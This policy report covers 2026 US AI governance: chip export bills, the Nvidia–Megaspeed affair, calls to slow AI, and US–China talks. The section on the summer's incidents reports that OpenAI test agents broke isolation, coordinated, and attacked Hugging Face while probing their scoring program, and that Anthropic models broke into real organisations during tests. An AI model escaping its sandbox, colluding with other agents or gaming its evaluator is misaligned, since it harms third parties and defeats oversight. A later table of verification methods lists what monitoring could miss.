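| Measure | What the public can see | How a company can object | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designation | Court records, once Anthropic sued | Lawsuits, but no hearing beforehand | Reliable military supply |
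| Order 14409 | The order, but not the tests | Decline to take part | Cyberattacks |
| June export controls | Little, until Bloomberg published the letter | Talks with officials, or a lawsuit | Foreign use of a model's hacking ability |
| Utah's HB 286 (not passed) | The bill and companies' safety plans | Hearings before passage, courts afterwards | Risks from large models, harm to children |

Security powers let the government act quickly. It acted three days after Anthropic released Fable, while Congress had spent more than a year arguing about a national standard. Testers with security clearances can also compare a model's abilities with what they know about foreign hackers, which they couldn't do in public. Some secrecy is sensible because a published list of dangerous tests would show attackers what to try.

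The June episode also showed the disadvantages. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger, so the company had to work out what to fix. Other developers couldn't learn from the letter which safeguards would be good enough for their own models. Because the government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time and Hegseth publicly celebrated the ban, it was hard to tell whether officials had acted on the evidence or on a grudge. A published standard that applied to every developer would have made that easier to judge.

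The episode also complicates the argument that regulation makes a country lose the AI race. With no notice, the ban kept Fable from paying customers for 18 days, which few of the state laws that the administration opposed would have done. Anthropic could presumably continue its research, although the ban on foreign employees would have made this harder. If speed matters as much as Cruz and OpenAI said, companies have good reason to prefer a predictable 30-day test to a ban that arrives by letter on a Friday evening.

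Amodei had written days before the ban that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated its support for such a power in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but wanted a law that made the process transparent and fair. Many hawks could accept such a law because it would let the government stop a dangerous release without stretching the meaning of "export". They would probably disagree with the governance-focused coalition about how much of the evidence to publish, and about whether a model that harms only Americans is a national security matter.

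## Congress moves to restrict chip sales, January to December 2026

In December 2025, President Trump let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, a decision that did not require a vote in Congress. Over the next year, members of both parties tried to put limits on such sales into law so that a president could not change them alone. By 3 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the NDAA for fiscal 2027. The AI OVERWATCH Act covers chip sales to China, the Chip Security Act covers tracking chips sold elsewhere, and the MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. By then, the AI OVERWATCH Act also covered renting chips abroad, the subject of a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act.

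### What OVERWATCH would review and what it would ban

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced OVERWATCH. Khawam describes the version of 21 January 2026, which applied to sales to China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and other countries under an American arms embargo.

| Type of chip | Example | What the Commerce Department would have to do |
|---|---|---|
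| Above a first threshold for processing power or memory bandwidth | Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X | Notify Congress before approving a licence |
| Above a second, higher threshold for processing power or performance density | Nvidia's best Blackwell chips | Refuse the licence |
| First marketed after 1 January 2026 and above the first threshold for processing power or density | A future chip designed for China | Refuse the licence |

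The last rule responded to Nvidia's habit of designing chips to fit just under each new limit. If Nvidia released a chip in 2027 that was exactly as fast as the H200, the department would have to refuse to license it for China, although it could still license the H200 itself. This removes much of the incentive to design around the rules, but it also makes a chip's treatment depend partly on when it went on sale. A new chip as slow as the H20 would probably escape the ban, though its fast memory might make it subject to review.

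The January bill would also have cancelled every existing licence to sell these chips to the listed countries. The department could not have issued new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for staying ahead of China. The thresholds would then have stayed fixed for at least 24 months. After that, officials could have changed them if other agencies agreed, Congress had been consulted and the change would not harm national security.

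OVERWATCH would have restricted China's access to chips while making exports easier outside the listed countries. American cloud companies that met security standards could have put chips in most foreign data centres without some of the usual licences, as long as they still owned and controlled the chips.

### Why Congress could rarely block a sale

The review procedure comes from the Arms Export Control Act, which has governed large American weapons sales since 1976. For chips, it would work like this:

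1. The Commerce Department tells the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee that it intends to approve a sale.
2. Congress has 30 days, or 60 during the summer recess, to pass a joint resolution against it.
3. The resolution goes to the president, who can sign or veto it.
4. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

A president whose department wants to approve a sale will probably veto a resolution against it. If every member votes, overriding the veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if all of them voted to override a veto and block a chip sale, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Members of Congress have introduced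 about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, and Khawam says none has stopped a sale.

The procedure is stronger than that record suggests. The State Department usually tells the committees about an arms sale informally, 20 to 40 days before the official notice. A senior committee member can then place a hold on the sale, and officials usually negotiate before going further. But this arrangement is voluntary, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite a hold. Khawam doubts that a similar practice would develop for chips, because OVERWATCH is meant to constrain an administration that opposes it.

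Advance notice would still have been useful in 2026. Mast did not release the Commerce Department's records of H200 approvals until November, and the records covered decisions made by May. Under OVERWATCH, the two committees would have heard about each sale before the department approved it.

Under the ban on stronger chips, the Commerce Department could not approve a sale of Blackwells, so the president would have no sale to protect with a veto. To resume sales, the president would have to persuade Congress to change the law or wait until officials could raise the thresholds. Unlike the arms sales law, the bill had no emergency waiver.

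Khawam would rather use the review procedure for the strongest chips too, because a ban can stay in force long after the reasons for it have gone. This worry is reasonable because the technology ages so quickly. But the procedure has never formally stopped a sale, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks selling Blackwells to China would be a serious mistake.

Some opponents said the bill would take away the president's authority over foreign affairs. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied "Correct" to a social media post that made this argument. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and presidents control exports mainly under laws Congress has passed. In the defence law for fiscal 1999, Congress moved commercial satellites to a stricter licensing system because it worried about technology reaching China. This precedent supports Congress's authority,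 but it is less encouraging about the policy because supporters of diffusion blame the satellite controls for helping foreign space industries grow.

### Checking where chips are

A ban on sales to China does not stop someone from buying chips in Singapore and shipping them to China. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, Eastland reports.

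One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key built into it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

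A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be busy. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. Officials would still have to visit the data centre, but they would know which chips to ask about.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Around the time of Huang's testimony to Congress, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for American government audits. The announcement weakens the technical objection, although a check designed for cooperative customers may not work against smugglers.

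### Chips rented abroad

A location check would not flag a chip in a Malaysian data centre, even if a company in Beijing was using it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would cover such use by extending export controls to chips accessed over a network.

To obey such a law, a cloud company would need to know who its customers are and who owns them, because a Singaporean start-up with a Chinese parent might rent the chips for its parent. If ChinaTalk's uncertain estimate of rentals is right, China would lose more than a third of its computing power under a perfectly enforced ban.

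The Commerce Department acted on rentals before Congress did. On 16 November it issued an interim rule, which Eastland calls a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from clusters of chips that could train advanced models. She reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed Commerce to issue it. A rule about training clusters might still let Chinese companies rent smaller numbers of chips to run finished models. Commerce can also withdraw the rule, as it did with the Diffusion Rule in 2025. The remote access provisions in OVERWATCH, backed by the Republican senator Dave McCormick, would be harder to undo.

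### What the votes show about the coalition

Members of both parties on the House Foreign Affairs Committee mostly voted together on several kinds of control. The committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0, the MATCH Act by 36 to 8, and OVERWATCH by 42 to 2 with one member voting present. Support was widest for the tracking in the Chip Security Act, which mainly burdens smugglers, and narrowest for MATCH, which would impose American rules on allies' companies. The totals don't show why members voted against a bill.

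The vote on OVERWATCH is the best evidence, because Republicans were voting to limit a Republican president. Most of the bill's cosponsors were Republicans, and conservative groups supported it, such as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and American Compass, which praised it as "how America First policy looks". Democrats risked less by opposing Trump. In September, Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described Senate Democrats pressuring him over his dealings with the Chinese leader.

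When asked about the H20 in 2025, Jim Banks's office said he trusted Trump's judgement. But in January 2026 he and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren announced that they would introduce a Senate version of OVERWATCH, and in July he got it into the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Nvidia scandal came more than three months later, so it cannot explain why the coalition formed.

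Khawam notes that some leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic, also favoured restrictions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a governance group, had taken part in the 2025 campaign against H20 sales. These supporters might agree on little besides chips. In November 2026, for example, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that wants to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Its members will also have to take positions on domestic rules, which are hard to predict from a vote against chip sales.

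### The campaign against OVERWATCH

Shortly before the committee voted in January, about a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, attacked OVERWATCH within two days of each other. Several called it a Democratic bill that would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China. The bill had a Republican sponsor, and it gave Congress a chance to block sales that the administration wanted to approve but gave Jeffries no power to approve any.

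The publication Model Republic found that the posts shared phrases, and that two contained the same typo, "AI" written with a lowercase L instead of a capital I. Several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had run paid political campaigns without disclosing them. This is good evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show who paid for the campaign, and Model Republic did not name a funder. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions". Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to the campaign.

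Nvidia's lobbying against the earlier GAIN AI Act is better documented, although the figures come from Banks, the bill's sponsor. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight a bill with that aim. He also said Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States, a remark Huang had made to reporters a year earlier. Huang said he didn't recall the remark and did not know the bill's details.

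On 1 December Huang repeated to House members his argument that the controls protect Huawei's home market. This argument is weaker against a ban on Blackwells than against a ban on every AI chip, because Trump, too, has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwells. Under a Blackwell ban, Nvidia could still sell weaker chips in China, which earned it $2.4 billion in the three months to October. Beijing also objected, calling the proposed curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

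### Whether the bills serve safety

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, tried to measure how closely 91 policies match aims such as national security and safety. They split each policy into passages of about 200 words and used a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They did the same for short descriptions of topics, such as export controls or incident reporting. A policy's score on a topic comes from the passage most similar to that topic's description, and its score on an aim is a weighted average of its scores on the topics that make up that aim.

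| Policy | National security | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 52.64 | 44.17 |
| Remote Access Security Act | 47.05 | 38.93 |
| New York's RAISE Act, on the safety of frontier models | 50.28 | 53.28 |
| Sherman Act of 1890, on monopolies | 40.71 | 36.51 |

The two chip bills score higher on national security than on safety, as expected, but the scores mean very little. The Remote Access Security Act scores only 2.4 points higher on safety than a law passed in 1890, and New York's safety law scores almost as high as OVERWATCH on national security. The method also measures what a text is about rather than what it requires, so a clause exempting developers from safety tests could score well on testing, as Carvão and colleagues acknowledge.

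The published figures for the chip bills also contain an error. OVERWATCH, the Remote Access Security Act and a federal rule on model weights have identical scores on all six national security topics. The highest score is 48.68, yet OVERWATCH's total is 52.64, and a weighted average can't be higher than its largest component. Applying the paper's weights to the six scores gives 43.61, the total printed for the rule on model weights. The same calculation gives the printed total for other policies, such as the Diffusion Rule, so someone may have copied one policy's scores into the other two rows. The totals for the bills could still be right, but readers can't check them.

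The bills' provisions serve two aims of the governance-focused coalition: fewer developers at the frontier and more time for American laboratories to do safety work. Tracking chips would also help a government later determine where large training runs could take place. But like the earlier chip rules, the provisions described here do not require any American laboratory to test its models, report incidents or accept an audit.

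The ban would also make it harder to carry out Belfield's proposal to trade the best chips for regulation and inspection of large training runs. Under the January version of OVERWATCH, a president could have offered China H200s in return for inspections, subject to review by Congress. Offering Blackwells would have required a change in the law or, later, in the thresholds. Hawks who fear that a president will trade security for a business deal would count this as an advantage. People who want an agreement with China on AI safety would lose one of the few things China might accept in exchange.

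### The Megaspeed allegations

The Singaporean company Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, was already facing allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang admitted to an affair with her and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, under pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance.

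The evidence for the various claims is uneven.

| Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed helped supply restricted chips to China | An allegation; the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November, which does not require a conviction |
| The former executive worked for Chinese intelligence | Reported as the conclusion of US officials; Huang says he never believed it |
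| Some Nvidia chips reached China | Huang accepted this under oath, according to Democratic representative Gregory Meeks |
| Nvidia knowingly sold chips to a customer that would divert them | Huang denies it |
| Nvidia's lawyers influenced the investigation of Megaspeed | Unproven; the case moved from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department after they made contact, and Commerce says it followed procedure |

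Huang's denial may not settle the legal question. The Business Times points out that export law treats deliberately avoiding the truth as a form of knowledge, so investigators will want to know what warnings Nvidia had and how it responded. Mast has accused Huang of "wilful blindness", but no court has found that he broke the law.

If the allegations are true, the Megaspeed case supports using location checks and making sellers look more closely at their customers. It gives less support to banning direct sales to China, because Megaspeed bought its chips in Singapore. Trump's intervention at Nvidia is more relevant to OVERWATCH. Republicans who had left chip sales to the president's judgement now saw him persuading Nvidia's directors to rehire a close ally while his own officials were supposed to be regulating the company.

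### The licensing records

The records that Mast released on 19 November are better evidence of official policy than the scandal is. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. The New York Times separately found that some approved buyers and server assemblers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of the Chinese armed forces.

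Officials approved a total close to the roughly 900,000 chips that Khawam estimated the January rule would allow, so they did not keep approvals well below the limit. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped selling H200s to China. The records therefore show what the administration was willing to allow, but not that the chips strengthened China.

Some lawmakers suspect that money influenced the approvals. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions. Meeks says Nvidia's reported $25 million gift towards a White House ballroom came months before the H200 approval. So far, nobody has shown that the gift led to the approval.

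### Into the defence bill

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then had to combine the two versions. The GAIN AI Act had failed at this stage a year earlier.

This time the chip bills survived. Jeffries and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, both supported adding chip restrictions. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last leader who had to agree, and did so on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified to his committee. Republican leaders also had a reason to act before January, when Democrats would take control of both chambers and could write their own version.

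Congress has passed a defence authorisation law every year for half a century, which makes it a good way to pass measures a president dislikes. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it, because he wanted more defence spending and money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%. He expected a deal in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips, but nobody has reported one.

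In early December Congress had neither published the final text nor voted on it, and accounts of the chip ban differ. Eastland reports that OVERWATCH would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for "at least 18 months", while Lau and colleagues, writing before the agreement of 3 December, say the revised bill would ban the most advanced chips permanently. Negotiators may have shortened the ban, or both accounts could be right if the final text works like the January version, which had no end date for the ban but let officials revise the thresholds after a fixed period.

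If Trump signed the law in late December and the ban lasted only 18 months, it would expire around the end of June 2028, leaving him nearly seven months of his term to approve Blackwell sales. If the ban were permanent, he or his successor would have to go back to Congress to allow them. Published accounts also don't say whether negotiators kept the clause cancelling existing licences, so it is unclear what would happen to the approvals for nearly 880,000 chips.

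## Calls to slow down and talks with China, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare ways of slowing AI development, and in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said development needed to slow. President Trump refused, saying the United States had to stay ahead of China. Less than two weeks later, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI.

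### The summer's incidents

METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that OpenAI had been testing about 1,200 agents on hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the program scoring their test worked. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

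The danger in these incidents came from American AI, whereas people who argue for denying chips to China usually see China as the danger and American AI as the protection. Export controls could not have prevented the incidents. A longer lead over China would not have helped either, since the leading country is likely to face each new danger first.

Hawks could reply that the damage was small, that the companies could run their tests more carefully without anyone changing their mind about China, and that a Chinese laboratory might have the same kind of accident and tell nobody. The last argument is the strongest, but anyone who makes it accepts that an accident in either country threatens both. If so, the United States has an interest in how carefully Chinese laboratories work, and chip controls do little to improve that.

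American law also did not guarantee that the public would hear about such accidents. IFP points out that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in late July. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a GitHub user's copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total later passed 1,300. According to Fortune (2026), the letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

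The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They answered the objection about China by saying that a slowdown would have to be international because no company or country could do it alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among American companies, none of which can risk slowing down alone. The request does not specify what Washington should do if China helps build the tools and then refuses to use them.

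IFP, which wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, published a long assessment of the letter in August, one of the more useful responses from people who care about the American lead. IFP found some evidence that AI companies were getting close to automating their own research, but noted that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in what models could do. It considered the risks of automated research plausible but hard to measure. It supported preparing to slow such research, but warned that a decision to slow AI progress "should not be taken lightly".

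IFP also tried to define "pacing" more precisely. In its version, officials and companies would first agree on which kinds of automated research were dangerous and at what point. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research or to getting existing AI into wider use. A hawk who accepts Jeffrey Ding's view of how countries gain power could like this plan, since it would shift some effort from inventing AI to spreading it.

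### Amodei's September essay

Dario Amodei went further than the letter. On 12 September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a guess by someone who sells the technology, though he can also see unreleased models.

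He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have, so that they can check how it trains and protects its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

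The steps don't have to happen in this order. They differ from Anthropic's earlier proposal, which Fudan University describes as a pause that would start only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and could check on each other. That proposal required China's participation. In September Amodei was willing to start with the democracies, so he needed another way to keep China from overtaking them.

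An Anthropic co-founder proposed restricting China's access to chips so that American laboratories would keep enough of a lead to slow down. He backed tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic had already argued that computing power was democracies' main advantage over China and that they should avoid squandering it.

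Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down. IFP estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months. If American laboratories worked at half speed while Chinese ones kept their current pace, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after 16 months. If both worked at half speed, China would need 16 months instead of eight to reach today's American level, and the United States would still be ahead. The lead would last longer if Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models.

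Amodei has a commercial interest in the slowdown he proposes, because it would help protect the position of the leading companies, including Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. His argument could still be right, but a government that adopted his plan would have to avoid permanently protecting the current leaders from competitors.

In the newsletter article *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much, and how that lead would turn into military domination. He also sees a tension in Amodei's essay, since AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances might not remain under US control.

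### Responses in Washington and Beijing

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay. Trump rejected it the next day, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. He said the United States was leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Chen, in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*). On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), a comment article for the website UnHerd, supports Trump's position.

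Trump's reply is a valid objection to the United States slowing down alone, but it doesn't address an agreement that would slow China as well, or an accident that seriously harms the leading country. It also depends on whoever builds the AI being able to control it, which the summer's incidents had put in doubt.

China's state-backed press was just as hostile, for the opposite reason. Chen reported that the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve American dominance and keep China out of the governance of AI, and said that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to chips while inviting it to cooperate. The Soviet Union had objected to the Baruch Plan for similar reasons. But Global Times editorials are not negotiating positions, and Chinese officials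 were preparing that month to discuss AI risks with American officials.

In November, Amodei (2026) restated his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, along with risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators. He still wanted both talks with China and export controls. He called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, a reason many hawks would agree with.

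### The White House Accord and the new AI post

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems far better than people.) The companies promised four layers of checks:

- internal controls on what their models can do, including controls to stop models from hacking into systems unintentionally;
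- a team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator; and
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. The heads of Microsoft and AMD didn't sign either, so Palantir's absence from the list is weak evidence of what defence companies think.

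The accord adopts parts of Amodei's first two steps, since the companies agreed to use outside evaluators and to meet regularly to set safety standards. But it doesn't limit how fast they improve their models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hawks who oppose any delay can accept this, since checks that run alongside development do little to shrink the US lead. The accord offers China little reassurance, because the reports go to each company's own directors, not to anyone a foreign government could question.

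Trump was then considering Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his "AI czar", according to Jornal do Comércio's *Trump anuncia acordo sobre autorregulação da IA com apoio de gigantes* (2026). On 4 October he put Clayton, who is his chief intelligence adviser and oversees 18 agencies, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. IFP had recommended that the Commerce Department lead, because it has the government's main experts on testing AI models. The intelligence agencies can better find out what Chinese laboratories are doing and catch spies in American ones. But they have less experience supervising American companies than the Commerce Department does, and Beijing may hesitate to share details of an accident with an office led by the head of American intelligence.

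### What voters were asked

The campaign behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* surveyed American voters, including roughly equal numbers who had backed Trump and Kamala Harris in 2024. It reports that neither group had a majority for "fast development, minimal regulation" on any issue. Both groups supported oversight by large margins, with slightly stronger support among Harris voters.

This suggests that Trump's supporters don't share his dislike of rules. It is weaker evidence of their views on racing China, because the option combined fast development with weak regulation, and voters who wanted fast development with strict safety tests had to reject it. The campaign also uses its own unflattering name, "race to replace", for the vision of AI that voters rejected. A fairer test of the hawks' case would be to tell people that American rules might let China catch up and ask whether they still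 want those rules.

### The US-China dialogue

The White House announced the new talks on 25 September, after Xi's state visit. According to its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would create a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The announcement contained no limits on AI development and no inspections.

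The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice of words, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. In its own statement, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. More importantly, Trump gave two accounts of what China wanted. Before the summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Afterwards, he told journalists that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead, Al Bayan reported. Xi said in public that AI must remain "always under human control", which is compatible with either account.

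The White House said the next exchange would be held by November. The Korea Times linked this to Trump and Xi's planned meeting at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that month. The two also expected to meet at the G20 in Miami in December, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. In his November essay, Amodei praised the incident channel and the encouragement of further cooperation, but he cited only steps announced in September.

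An incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. Suppose a group of American agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank. Beijing might take it for an American cyberattack, and Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened and help to stop it. Neither country would give up any power by doing this. But officials can only report an accident they know about. When agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that the agents were probably its own. If the target had been a Chinese bank, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing for a week, or might have sincerely denied that Americans were involved.

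### The realist case for a limited agreement

Realists don't rule out deals with rivals. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control rests on the idea that even enemies prefer some of the same outcomes. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles because some weapons made both less safe. During Xi's visit, Trump called for nuclear arms talks with Russia and China, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

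The realist case for an agreement is strongest for dangers that could destroy either state, such as a loss of control over very capable AI, or that would help a third party, such as a terrorist group with a biological weapon. Realists think states want to survive, and a state that collapses can't compete. But if an AI accident weakened the United States and China by the same amount, the gap in power between them would stay the same, and a government that looked only at the gap would have no reason to prevent it. Realists also have no particular reason to negotiate over biased hiring programs or lost jobs.

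An agreement would also have to be reciprocal, and preferably start small. Fujimoto and Benz recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits. The incident channel is one such measure. IFP proposes that the two governments next use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for a period of very rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of checking compliance. If one side stopped at any stage, the other could stop too and would have lost little.

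A large American lead would make an agreement safer for the United States. If both countries agreed to work at half speed and China secretly worked at full speed, it would need 16 months to close an eight-month gap, which would give the United States time to detect the violation. This is why Amodei and IFP want stronger export controls as well as talks. But China could close the gap much sooner if the secret work was on AI that speeds up its own development.

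### The case for distrust

The history of nuclear arms control gives less support to the idea that a country can keep a large lead and also reach an agreement. In Fujimoto and Benz's account, the United States spent the 1940s and 1950s trying to lock in its advantage over the Soviet Union. The major agreements came after most of that advantage had gone. A state far ahead has little reason to accept limits, and its rival will suspect that they are meant to keep it behind. If the United States and China both developed AI at half speed, China would stay behind for twice as long, so a Chinese realist would probably want something in return, such as chips, which American hawks would refuse to give.

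AI is also harder to negotiate over than missiles. Fujimoto and Benz cite three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023. Private companies lead the work, AI is digital and needs less visible infrastructure than nuclear weapons, and it changes so fast that a treaty might be out of date before anyone signed it. Even nuclear agreements have ended, including New START, which limited American and Russian warheads and expired in February 2026.

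*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, so two rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Each could then think an equal limit favoured the other. The paper also suggests that advanced AI might help monitor an agreement or let states make promises they couldn't break. However, the two countries would need the agreement before they had such AI.

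A government that expects its rival to cheat should refuse a promise it can't check, but it should still want a channel for communicating about incidents. Distrust therefore doesn't justify refusing every agreement. It is harder to determine how much the government could check.

### What inspectors could verify

In the 1980s the Soviet Union had two missiles that looked the same from outside. A treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz say AI has no equivalent test, because nobody can measure a model and prove to experts on both sides that it won't do harm. Inspectors would have to check something easier, such as how a data centre uses its chips.

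IFP describes several ways to do this, but none is ready for use. The table lists them alongside the location checks that the Chip Security Act would introduce for exported chips.

| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a registered chip is | What the chip is doing; Huawei's chips; chips that someone has disconnected |
| Meters on a data centre's power use | Whether it is probably training a model or serving users | Research by AI agents, which may look like ordinary use |
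| Secure features built into chips | Particular facts about a chip's work, without exposing the data | Chips that lack the features or that someone has tampered with |
| Running a sample of jobs again | Whether the operator described its work truthfully | Work at sites the operator never declared |
| An AI inspector that reads secret records, answers one question and has its memory wiped | Whether those records show a breach | Records that the operator hid or forged |
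| Satellites, spies and chip sales records | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites, and often what a site is for |

Power meters might identify a large training run, but they would have trouble detecting automated AI research, which is what Amodei most wants to slow. An agent writing code for the next AI model uses chips in much the same way as an agent writing code for a bank.

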